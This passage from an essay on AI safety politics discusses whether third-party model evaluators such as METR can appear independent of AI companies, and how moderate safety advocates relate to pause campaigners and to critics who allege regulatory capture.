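Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried, and that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. These are strong arguments that the fear is sincere, but sincerity doesn't make an evaluator independent. The investor Gavin Baker, whom Olson quotes, had no doubt that Amodei meant what he said about regulation, but thought the rules would be good for Anthropic's business and did not want "a few humans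 in control of intelligence".

Elmore warned of this problem in 2023, saying that the public finds it strange to help build a dangerous technology in order to protect people from it, and may suspect safety researchers inside companies of insincerity or regulatory capture. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US made a similar point to Transformer, drawing on his years in climate policy. He complained that some people in AI safety still divide the companies into good guys and bad guys.

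This complicates the advice that moderates should distance themselves from radicals. An evaluator that publicly criticises PauseAI may reassure a company's managers, but Sacks could take the criticism as further proof that the evaluator is on the company's side. Pause campaigns could make this worse by repeating the accusation, but they could also help, because a moderate who occasionally works with them is harder to dismiss as an industry ally.

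Moderates can look independent without involving PauseAI. They can demand things the companies would rather avoid, as the September coalition did when it asked for compulsory audits instead of voluntary promises, or publish findings that embarrass a company, as METR did with OpenAI's monitoring. Olson also reported that some people with Washington connections were thinking of starting their own evaluators. These would begin without METR's ties to Anthropic, but they would need the same access to unreleased models, which only the companies or a new law could give them.
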